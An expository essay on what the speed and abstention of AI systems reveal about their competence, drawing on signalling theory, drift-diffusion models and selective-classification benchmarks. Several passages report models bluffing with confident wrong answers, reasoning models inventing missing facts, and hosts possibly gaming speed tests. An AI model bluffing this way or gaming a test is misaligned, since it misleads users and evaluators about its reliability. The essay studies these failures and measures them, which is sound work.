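# What the timing of an AI system's answers reveals about its competence

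## Timing, competence and what makes a signal honest

An AI system that receives a question must decide when to answer as well as what to answer. It can reply at once, work through the problem first, wait for more evidence, hand the question to someone else or decline. What those choices reveal is a question for both machine learning, which builds and measures such systems, and signalling theory, the part of economics and biology that studies when behaviour reveals a quality nobody can observe directly. A *commitment* is an answer that others can see and hold against the one who gave it, and the *commitment time* is whatever the system used up before giving it.

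Take two systems with the same decision in front of them. A simulated laboratory has produced a sample, some noisy measurements of its quality have come in, and the system must accept the sample or reject it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a setting that allows no reasoning before the answer, typically replies in 1.4 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5, which may reason first, typically takes 7.8. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, put 160 hard decisions of this kind to both models. Sonnet chose the better action 17% of the time and Opus 88%. (Sonnet could do worse than a coin because "hard" here meant that two obvious rules of thumb both gave the wrong answer.)

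In the same experiment, slower systems were not always more accurate, so someone who saw only the response times could not safely trust whichever system was slower. Claude Fable 5.1 was the slowest, at 10.2 seconds, and was right on 60% of the hard decisions. Opus with a paid option for faster output took 3.2 seconds and was right on 91%. Sonnet's speed was also not its own choice, because the experimenters had picked the setting.

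### Four ways of being early

"Early" can mean after fewer seconds or after fewer tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. A model that reasons produces a *reasoning trace* before its answer, and the length of that trace measures how much work the model did. In a quiz where the host reads out clues one after another, an early answer comes after few clues, however long the system spent on each. Among several forecasters, early means first. This last measure depends on when the others answer, so the same forecast at the same hour may be first in one group and fifth in another, and an agent may wait to see what the others do.

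An answer's arrival time can closely track the number of tokens spent on reasoning. When Barazandeh and colleagues sent requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 one at a time, the rank correlation between the two was 0.89, and 0.92 in a repeat. Arrival time is therefore a fair substitute for a token count for one model under steady conditions. But conditions are seldom steady for a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and answers many customers at once.

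The same researchers ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it 8 requests at once, then 56. With reasoning on, the mean wait rose from 39 to 87 seconds, while the answers grew only from 1,359 to 1,430 tokens. Slower generation accounts for about 38 of the 48 extra seconds, a longer delay before the first token for another 8, and longer answers for less than 2. With reasoning off, the model wrote seven tokens each time, and they arrived after 2.6 seconds with 8 requests and 14.2 seconds with 56.

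*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) distinguishes two ways load can delay an answer. A server that generates many responses together may take longer on each step, and a full server keeps new requests waiting. Input length and network delay also add to the total time. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared companies that host the same openly available models and found that speed varied enough between hosts to change how applications performed.

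A host can also manipulate timing by serving test requests faster than ordinary ones. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, bars providers from processing the firm's test requests in smaller batches than ordinary customers get, because smaller batches make each request faster. For reasoning models, the firm prefers to measure the time to the first token of the answer itself, which includes the time spent reasoning. That is the right interval to measure, but server load and distance from the server still affect it.

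Some of this variation probably won't average out as noise. Hosts compress a model's weights and tune its software to save time and money, which can reduce accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when it launched an index of how much accuracy each host preserves. The faster of two copies of the same model may therefore be the less accurate one. Load can also change the answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the number of requests in a batch, which alters the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. The rounding errors then differ, so the same question can get a different reply even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

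### Competence, confidence and calibration

*Competence* here means how often a system would be right on a given set of questions if it had to answer them all. Opus's 88% measures competence because its only options were to accept or reject. A system that is allowed to skip questions can be right more often on the ones it answers, even if it knows no more.

*Confidence* is the probability a system attaches to a single answer, as in "reject, 90% sure". *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety are right. Calibration does not imply competence. A system that gets 30% of its answers right and states 30% confidence in each one is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong.

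That system's confidence is also useless for picking out its good answers, because it never varies. The standard measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Suppose a model gives three right answers after 200, 300 and 700 tokens and two wrong ones after 500 and 900. Ranking shorter answers higher puts the right answer first in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

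Measured AUROCs vary a good deal. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, the confidence that agents stated at their final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 for telling success from failure. For output length, which is a timing signal, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where the low end is barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

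Used this way, AUROC measures how well a single system's right answers can be separated from its wrong ones. Two systems might both score 0.8 even if one is right twice as often as the other, so finding out which is stronger takes a different calculation.

### The test for any signal

An early answer is evidence of competence to the extent that competent systems answer early more often than others do. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

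P(early | competent) / P(early | not competent)

After an early answer, the odds that a system is strong equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how often strong systems answer early to how often weak ones do. If the system is equally likely to be strong or weak, the prior odds are 1 to 1. If strong systems answer early on 60% of questions and weak ones on 20%, the ratio is 3, the new odds are 3 to 1, and the chance that the system is strong rises from 50% to 75%. If weak systems instead answer early on 80% of questions, the ratio is 0.75 and the chance falls to 43%.

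The strong systems were the same in both cases, so studying only strong systems cannot show that speed is a good sign. Researchers must also measure weak systems on the same questions, using the same definition of "early". Changing the hosting may also change the ratio in seconds, even though no system has learned anything.

A late answer is also evidence. In the first case, strong systems are late on 40% of questions and weak ones on 80%, so a late answer halves the odds that a system is strong, lowering the chance from 50% to 33%. The initial share of strong systems also matters more than people tend to expect. If only one system in ten is strong, an on-time answer, with its ratio of 3, raises the chance from 10% to just 25%.

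### What keeps a signal honest

A likelihood ratio describes how systems behave now. That behaviour may change once systems are rewarded for looking competent, because incompetent systems then have a reason to copy competent ones. An *honest signal* is behaviour that competent systems show more often than incompetent ones because the incompetent ones would not benefit from copying it.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic account of how a signal can stay honest, using hiring as its example. An employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Education in this example teaches nothing the employer can use. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least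 some cutoff level of education and 1 to everyone else.

If the cutoff is 1.5, a less productive applicant who studies that long ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better to skip school and take the wage of 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and does better to study. The employer's belief about education therefore proves correct, as it does for any cutoff between 1 and 2. Everyone studies if the cutoff is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2.

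So the signal has to be harder for the less competent to produce. Spence called this condition necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of one unit or three, one unit would be easy enough for both groups to get, and nobody would find three worthwhile. There are also stable outcomes in which everyone gets the same education because the employer expects it, so it carries no information. A characteristic can also work as a signal for one kind of job and fail for another, since acquiring it may get easier with one ability but not with another.

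What would play the part of the tuition fee for an AI system? The obvious candidate is the price of being wrong. Imagine a bonus for answering early, a fine of 10 for an early answer that proves wrong, and nothing for a system that waits. A strong system that errs on 10% of its early answers expects to pay 1 in fines, and a weak one that errs on 50% expects to pay 5. Any bonus between 1 and 5 then draws early answers from the strong system alone. Remove the fine and both answer early, whatever they know. (This assumes that the system, or whoever trains it, responds to the fine at all.)

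Spence's job applicants also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas a model that answers millions of questions can build one, because somebody can track how often it is right. But a user who has a single question and no access to that record is in much the same position as Spence's employer.

Economists call claims that carry no such cost *cheap talk*, though these claims can sometimes be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe an applicant, Sally, and a company with one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the company learns nothing from her answer. If she wants to seem only somewhat more able than she is, vague claims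 can still be informative but precise ones cannot.

An AI system's statement that it is 95% sure is talk of this kind, unless someone later holds the system to account for that figure. A quick reply can be too, if speed impresses users and mistakes go unnoticed, because the system can then suggest ability without any penalty for being wrong.

A third possibility, which biologists have worked out most fully, is that some traits vary with quality for reasons unrelated to informing anyone, and observers can read them as *cues*. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) uses a bird's tail as its example. Each male has a tail length that suits his own flight best, and in the model this length increases with his quality. A poor male who grows the tail of a good one departs from his own best length and flies less well. When the best length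 rises steeply with quality, imitation requires a large departure, so good males need to exaggerate very little to stand apart. They have to exaggerate more when it rises gently, because imitation then requires a smaller departure; halving the slope roughly doubles the exaggeration among the best males.

This corrects a common reading of signalling theory, that honest signals must be costly. Alan Grafen's older biological model, as *The Handicap Principle* describes it, did conclude that honest signals are costly, and costlier for low-quality males. In the later model, honest signallers may bear almost no cost, provided that faking would be costly. In Biernaskie and colleagues' account, selection starts to turn a cue into a signal as soon as anyone gains by exaggerating it.

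The length of a reasoning trace could well be a cue of this sort, a by-product of how much work the model needed. It would be less reliable if developers began to reward short traces for their own sake. For each of the four measures of "early", we therefore need to ask whether an AI system's timing is a signal that weak systems could copy but would lose by copying, a claim that any system could make without loss, or a by-product of its working that nobody has yet had reason to fake.

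## How knowledge, difficulty and caution set the time of an answer

The *drift-diffusion model* is a standard account in psychology of how long it takes to choose between two answers. In this model, an agent collects evidence that favors the correct answer on average but is noisy from moment to moment. Its *stopping rule*, which determines when it has enough evidence to commit, is to answer once the evidence for either side reaches a *threshold*.

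The agent keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the right answer raises the total and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. On average the total rises by m per unit of time (the *drift*), but noise of strength s also moves it up and down at random. The agent gives the right answer if the total reaches +d first and the wrong answer if it reaches −d first. A high m can mean that the agent knows a lot or that the question is easy. A high d means that the agent is cautious, since it waits for more evidence before answering.

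Accuracy follows from a symmetry. Every path the total can take to +d has a mirror image that ends at −d after exactly the same time. Because of the drift, the upward path is exp(2md/s²) times as likely as its mirror image, so those are the odds that the answer is right:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2md/s²))

The mean time follows from where the total ends up. It stops at +d when the agent is right and at −d when it is wrong, which averages out at d × (2 × accuracy − 1), or d × tanh(md/s²). (The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.) Since the total rises by m per unit of time, the mean time is that average divided by m:

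mean time = (d/m) × tanh(md/s²)

*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* writes both formulas using only the ratio of threshold to drift and the ratio of drift to noise, so an example can set s to 1 without losing anything. Here are three agents with s = 1:

| Agent | Drift m | Threshold d | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Strong and cautious | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 98% |
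| Weak and hasty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 62% |

The fastest agent is the least accurate and the slowest is the most accurate. The two strong agents have equal knowledge, but one takes two and a half times as long because it requires twice as much evidence before answering. It is more competent only in the sense that more of its answers are right. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains this *speed-accuracy trade-off*, in which a lower evidence threshold gives faster answers and more errors. An observer who saw only the times could not tell whether an agent was quick because of its knowledge or because of a low threshold.

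### Slow because careful, slow because stuck

Harder questions also slow an agent down, but they make its answers less accurate. An agent with a threshold of 1 takes 0.48 on an easy question (m = 2) and gets 98% of such questions right. On a hard one (m = 0.25), it takes 0.98 and is right 62% of the time. Slower answers are therefore more often right when caution varies and more often wrong when difficulty varies, and a sample of answers may contain both patterns. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) cites a study by Gill and Prowse of a number-guessing game in which players who took longer than others earned more, but any given player earned less on the decisions that took longer.

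In the basic model, if all the questions are equally hard and the threshold is fixed, a quick answer is as likely to be right as a slow one, because each path to the right answer has a mirror-image path to the wrong answer that takes equally long. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* shows that this model is incompatible with data from both humans and rats, and looks for an explanation in kinds of variability that the model leaves out.

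An agent may also adjust its threshold to the difficulty. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, proved that the drift-diffusion process is the most accurate one for a given speed, and that some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the number of right answers per unit of time. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* gives their formula for it. If e is the error rate, the time spent deliberating, as a share of all the other time each question takes up, should be

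1 / [1/(e ln((1 − e)/e)) + 1/(1 − 2e)]

Suppose reading, replying and waiting for the next question take ten seconds. The agent should then deliberate for 0.4 seconds on questions it will get 99% right, 1.9 seconds on those it will get 80% right, and 0.5 seconds on those so hard that it will get only 55% right. More thought would barely help with the hardest questions, so it does best to guess. A quick answer from such an agent may therefore mean either that it knows the answer or that more thought wasn't worth the time.

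### Telling knowledge from caution

An observer with an answer key can calculate m and d from an agent's accuracy and mean answer time. With s = 1 and accuracy p, the product md equals ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), and the ratio d/m equals the mean time divided by 2p − 1. The weak and hasty agent has an accuracy of 62% and a mean time of 0.24, which give a product of 0.25 and a ratio of 1, so m and d are both 0.5.

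Measured response times also include time spent on things other than weighing evidence, such as pressing a key. *Participation of the Classical Speech Areas in Auditory Long-Term Memory*, a study of memory for sounds, separated out this time with a simplified method called EZ-diffusion. The method uses accuracy and the mean and variance of the response times to estimate the drift, the threshold and the time spent on everything else. It assumes that this other time is constant, so it adds to the mean but does not change the variance.

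Without an answer key, it helps to know how hard the questions are. Imagine an expert with m = 4 and d = 1, who answers in 0.25 on average, about as fast as the weak and hasty agent. Now make the questions four times harder, so that each agent's drift falls to a quarter. The expert takes three times as long as before. The hasty agent slows by 2%, because noise soon carries it over its low threshold whatever the question. (This assumes that neither changes its threshold when it sees what is coming.)

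An observer can also use answer times to rank agents by knowledge if all of them use the same threshold. With d = 1, the strong agent takes 0.76 on average and a weak one with half the drift takes 0.92. But the times of single answers vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.74, so the observer would need about 135 answers from each agent before the gap reached twice its standard error.

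People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way, at least when judging what someone likes. The same model applies to choices of taste, where the drift depends on how much more a person likes one option than the other. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated the strength of the chooser's preference on a scale where 50 meant a strong preference, and their ratings fell by about 3 points for every extra second. Another group saw a person pick A over B quickly and A over C slowly. They guessed, as the model predicts, that the person would prefer C to B, though without much confidence.

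Gates and colleagues also told viewers whether the person choosing was feeling cautious or careless. Viewers inferred stronger preferences when the chooser was cautious, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that viewers will give speed more weight when the chooser is cautious, because a careful person's quick decision reveals more about their preference. Viewers did this in only one of three experiments, and the effect was small.

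### Hesitation in a crowd

*Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* (Frydman and Krajbich, 2022) tested whether people benefit from seeing how long others take to decide. The study put 72 students into groups of eight, with new groups each round. A hidden state was equally likely to be A or B, and each student received a private hint that was right two times out of three. The students predicted the state one after another, seeing all earlier predictions, and earned $1 for a correct prediction. In half the rounds, they also saw how many seconds each predecessor had taken. Every turn lasted ten seconds however fast the student chose, so in the other rounds nobody could work out these times by watching the clock.

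Games like this can produce an *information cascade*, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. After two predictions of A, a third student whose hint points to B should still predict A, because the earlier choices imply two hints for A against one for B. Everyone after that should do the same, so their choices no longer reveal their hints. The students copied earlier choices less readily than this reasoning predicts. When the earlier choices went against their own hint by two, they were about equally likely to follow the hint or the others, and this was roughly when they took longest to choose.

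The students' response times held information about their hints that their choices did not. In rounds where times were hidden from the others, students who went along with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own hint agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it disagreed. The gap remained when Frydman and Krajbich compared only students who had seen the same unanimous run of predictions, although it was no longer detectable after a run of seven.

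Later students made use of this. Take those from fourth place onwards whose hint contradicted the choice just before theirs. When they could see times, they followed their own hint in 65.5% of cases after a slow predecessor and 33.1% after a fast one, with the dividing line at about two seconds. When they could not, the figures were 42.7% and 38.0%, a difference that chance could explain. (A sentence in the paper has students *contradicting* their hints at these rates, but its graph and regression show that they followed them.)

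In these conflicts the students earned 58 cents per prediction with times visible and 56 cents without, which is not a significant difference. They had little to gain, since in the researchers' simulations even times that revealed every hint perfectly raised average earnings only from 64 to 68 cents. The information matters most when the first two hints are both wrong and lead the group toward the wrong prediction, which happens in one round out of nine. In those rounds visible times raised earnings from 11 to 30 cents.

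Slowness was unusually easy to interpret in this experiment. Slower students were no more accurate than faster ones, so differences in caution did not complicate the interpretation. Students earned money only for their own predictions, so they had no reason to disguise a hesitation, and their times were much the same whether or not others could see them. Hesitation was therefore a cue to which hint a student held, which is different from competence because everyone's hints were equally reliable.

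### Hesitation with money at stake

In bargaining, people do have a reason to hide their doubts. Konovalov and Krajbich had sellers offer buyers a voucher that was worthless to the seller and worth between 0 and 100 to the buyer, who alone knew the value. If the buyer refused the first price, the seller named a second and final one, but any gains from a deal were then a fifth smaller. A buyer might refuse a decent price in the hope of a better one. Refusing a price of 30 is easy for a buyer who values the voucher at 35 and harder for one who values it at 50, so if both refuse, the second should take longer.

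In every version of the experiment, buyers refused more slowly the more they stood to gain from accepting. Sellers could exploit this. In one experiment, 66 students saw recorded refusals and how long each had taken, then named a new price, and 57 of them tended to ask for more after slower refusals. They earned 14.1 units on average, compared with 11.6 for sellers who had bargained without seeing any times.

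A further 90 students bargained live, once with times hidden and once with times visible, in either order. In the visible version, the seller got a message the moment the buyer decided. In the second half of the sessions, sellers whose first price was refused earned 13.7 units with times visible and 10.7 with times hidden. Buyers earned 18.4 with times visible and 21.1 with times hidden, though that difference is less certain (p = 0.1). Buyers decided faster when they knew the seller could see their timing, but their times still reflected how good the offer was, so hurrying hid only part of the information.

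Students who started with the visible version ignored timing. Sellers' second prices were unrelated to how long buyers had taken, and buyers showed little sign of managing their speed. The instructions had mentioned that the seller would see when the buyer decided, but this was one detail among many in an unfamiliar game. For students who had already played the hidden version, it was the only change. Those who started with the visible version probably overlooked the times, since students who paid attention to them knew how to interpret them.

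Similar patterns appear outside the laboratory, over much longer periods. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, analysed about a million exchanges on eBay. The median time sellers took to accept an offer fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours as offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price. The median time to refuse rose from 1.3 hours to 1.8 hours as offers rose from almost nothing to 70%. The researchers then made 3,586 offers, varying the size at random, and confirmed the effect on acceptances. The effect on refusals was about as large as before, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of.

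Knowledge and caution are also easy to confuse in the eBay data. Experienced sellers accepted offers faster, and Cotet and colleagues' drift-diffusion fit showed that these sellers had lower thresholds and were more inclined to accept in general. A buyer who took a quick yes as a sign of an especially generous offer would therefore be partly misled.

Buyers' responses to refusals also departed from the theory. A slow refusal should encourage a second offer, because it suggests that the seller nearly accepted, but buyers were less likely to make another offer after a slow refusal. Cotet and colleagues tested several explanations, including impatience, and found support for none of them. About 38% of sellers had set automatic limits for accepting or refusing offers. Buyers can't judge from the speed of an automatic reply how close the seller was to deciding differently, and the researchers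 left such replies out of their main analysis.

### The price of faking speed

Konovalov and Krajbich argue that response times are not cheap talk, because a person who hurries decides on less evidence and makes more mistakes. According to the formulas, the strong agent can halve its mean time from 0.76 to 0.38 only by lowering its threshold from 1 to about 0.66, which reduces its accuracy from 88% to 79%. An agent that wants to seem slow can make up its mind and then wait, as a poker player with a good hand might, and it loses nothing unless the opportunity disappears in the meantime.

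But the accuracy lost by hurrying does not by itself make speed an honest signal, because less able agents lose less, the reverse of Spence's condition. When a weak agent (m = 0.5, d = 1) halves its time, its accuracy falls from 73% to 67%, a drop of 6 points compared with 9 for the strong agent. An agent that knows nothing loses nothing by hurrying, because it is right half the time however long it waits. Something else has to deter weak agents from bluffing, such as a fine for wrong early answers. The fine would apply to all of a weak agent's early mistakes, not just the few extra ones caused by rushing.

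### Assumptions a language model need not meet

In the drift-diffusion model, more time means more evidence. A language model with reasoning switched off does not gather evidence in this way, and its response time may depend mostly on server load, as Qwen3-8B's did. If so, the timing of its reply would reveal little about doubt, like the timing of replies generated by eBay's automatic limits. If the load keeps changing, an observer also cannot subtract the waiting time as a constant, as EZ-diffusion does.

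A model that reasons before answering comes closer to the drift-diffusion model, with tokens in place of seconds. But the drift-diffusion model assumes fresh noise at every moment, so errors tend to cancel out over time, whereas each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Unless the system can look things up or run calculations with outside tools, longer reasoning also works from the same prompt and trained weights. It may draw out what the model already knows, but it doesn't add new measurements.

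The system may not set its own threshold either. A language model can stop because it has reached its operator's token limit, or because its training rewarded short answers. The length of its reasoning then partly reflects a choice made by its operator or developer. Two models from different developers may not share a threshold, so ranking them by how briefly they reason risks the same mistake as ranking the three agents by speed.

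Drift can also point towards the wrong answer. Any positive m keeps accuracy above 50%, yet Sonnet was right on only 17% of the hard laboratory decisions in Barazandeh and colleagues' experiment. In a drift-diffusion model, accuracy that low requires a negative m, meaning that the evidence, as the system weighs it, favours the wrong action. The same happens in people with a firm misconception. When m is negative, more caution lowers accuracy. With m = −0.5, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 cuts accuracy from 38% to 12%.

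Perhaps the biggest difference is that a language model can answer faster without becoming less accurate. In that same experiment, the paid option for faster output more than halved Opus's response time without lowering its accuracy. A person who wants to answer in half the time must gather less evidence, whereas a company can run the same computation on faster hardware. Hurrying would make a language model less accurate only if it left out tokens that would have improved the answer.

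## Declining to answer and handing a question over

A system that is still uncertain after using all its evidence can answer anyway, decline, or pass the question to someone else. Declining, or *abstention*, is the extreme case of a late answer, one that never comes. How often a system abstains depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on its knowledge, so frequent abstention does not necessarily indicate ignorance.

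### The price of a mistake

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention earns nothing. If the system has probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > k/(1 + k)

Under what engineers call Chow's rule, a system answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold. The rule is named after C. Chow, whose 1970 paper analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the threshold is 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. A penalty of 9 points raises the threshold to 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. A quiz player can apply the rule again after each new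 clue.

The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated. A system that is right 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence will still answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and it will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions a system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those questions. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe a system that can decline to answer as a classifier that always produces an answer and a selection function that determines whether to release it. The usual selection function is a confidence score with a threshold, according to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024).

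Moving the threshold changes both quantities, and the *risk-coverage curve*, which the same benchmark study credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), plots one against the other. To draw it, a tester collects an answer to every question, including those the system would have withheld, and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester then lowers the threshold past one answer at a time and works out the error rate so far. Here is the calculation for five answers:

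| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | No | 60% | 33% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | No | 100% | 40% |

At full coverage the system answers everything, so the right-hand end of the curve gives its competence, here 60%. The rest of the curve depends on how well confidence ranks the answers. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay around 40% at every coverage, but here it averages 20%. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that researchers often compare models by the area under this curve. A smaller area is better.

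An operator can set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many questions as that allows, or set the share of questions the system answers and minimize its errors. Either way, the operator's choice determines the abstention rate. A published abstention rate therefore shows what share of questions the system answered, but not how often those answers were wrong.

### Two models that abstain equally often

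Two calibrated models can abstain equally often even when one is much more accurate. Suppose that, on 100 questions, model A has a 95% chance of being right on half and a 70% chance on the other half, while model B's chances are 80% and 40%. If both had to answer everything, A would get 82.5% right and B 60%. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, both answer 50 questions and abstain on 50.

If B's threshold drops to 0.3, perhaps because its developer trained it on tests that didn't penalize mistakes, B answers every question while A, the better model, still skips half. If A's threshold falls to 0.65 instead and B's stays at 0.75, the better model abstains less.

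| Model and threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no fine | Score with a fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.75 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 47.5 | 40 |
| A at 0.65 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 82.5 | 30 |
| B at 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B at 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |

On a test that counts only right answers, B, which guesses, would outscore the careful A by 60 to 47.5. If the test also deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, A would outscore B by 100 points.

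An abstention rate alone puts only loose limits on a model's competence, even if an observer knows that the model is calibrated and uses a threshold of 0.75. Every question the model answered then had at least a 75% chance of a right answer, and every question it skipped had at most a 75% chance. If it answered half of them, its competence is between 37.5% and 87.5%, a range that includes both A and B. A model that answers 90% of the questions could even be less competent than one that answers 10%, because the first could have a competence as low as 67.5% and the second as high as 77.5%. An observer who doesn't know the threshold can't set even these limits.

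The rate at which a model declines to answer is more useful for comparing topics within one model than for comparing models. If a calibrated model with a fixed confidence threshold declines a larger share of questions about law than about medicine, it has less confidence in its legal answers. Comparing models also requires the numbers of right and wrong answers, preferably at several thresholds or with every model forced to answer.

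### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) checked ten widely used tests and found that nine mark each answer only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are teaching them to bluff. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

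Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which reverses Chow's rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold. (Their paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) When the penalty is hidden, a bold model does best if it is small and a cautious model does best if it is large. When the instructions state the penalty, one model can adjust its caution and do best at every level. Testers can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises, which would trace a risk-coverage curve without asking for a confidence score.

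OpenAI's web article about this research, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives a real case that resembles the two-model example. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model is two points more accurate, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. The newer model would also have matched the older one's accuracy by guessing right on two of every 52 questions it skipped, so it is probably the more competent model.

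By late 2026, at least one prominent ranking penalized wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and scores abstentions as zero. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, led with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%.

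The same ranking lists a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. For Fable 5.2 that is roughly 12 in 21, or 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came third with 8%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier edition, another tiny model came first with 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would get the best possible score, 0%. A low rate is useful evidence that a model seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it doesn't measure how often the model has the right one.

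A new version of a model may also have a different threshold for answering. The AI company Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to reference material. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and only the threshold changed, the extra answers were right a little less than half the time. Someone who saw only the rise in right answers would conclude that the newer model knew more.

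### Questions that nobody can answer

Chow's rule concerns questions that have an answer, whether or not the system knows it. Other questions have no answer because they omit a vital fact or rest on a false premise. A model that declines these is responding correctly, which shows a different kind of competence.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One question says a drug is prescribed for a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting background needed to solve them. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

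Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, where developers had trained them most. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it and went on to answer.

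When the researchers raised the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards definite answers a program can check. A separate comparison supports this. In a family of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

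Access to a search engine also makes models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 answerable and unanswerable questions, matched for length and subject. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Searching longer continued to lower one model's abstention after its accuracy had stopped improving. A system that spends a long time on an unanswerable question may therefore be more likely to end with a confident reply.

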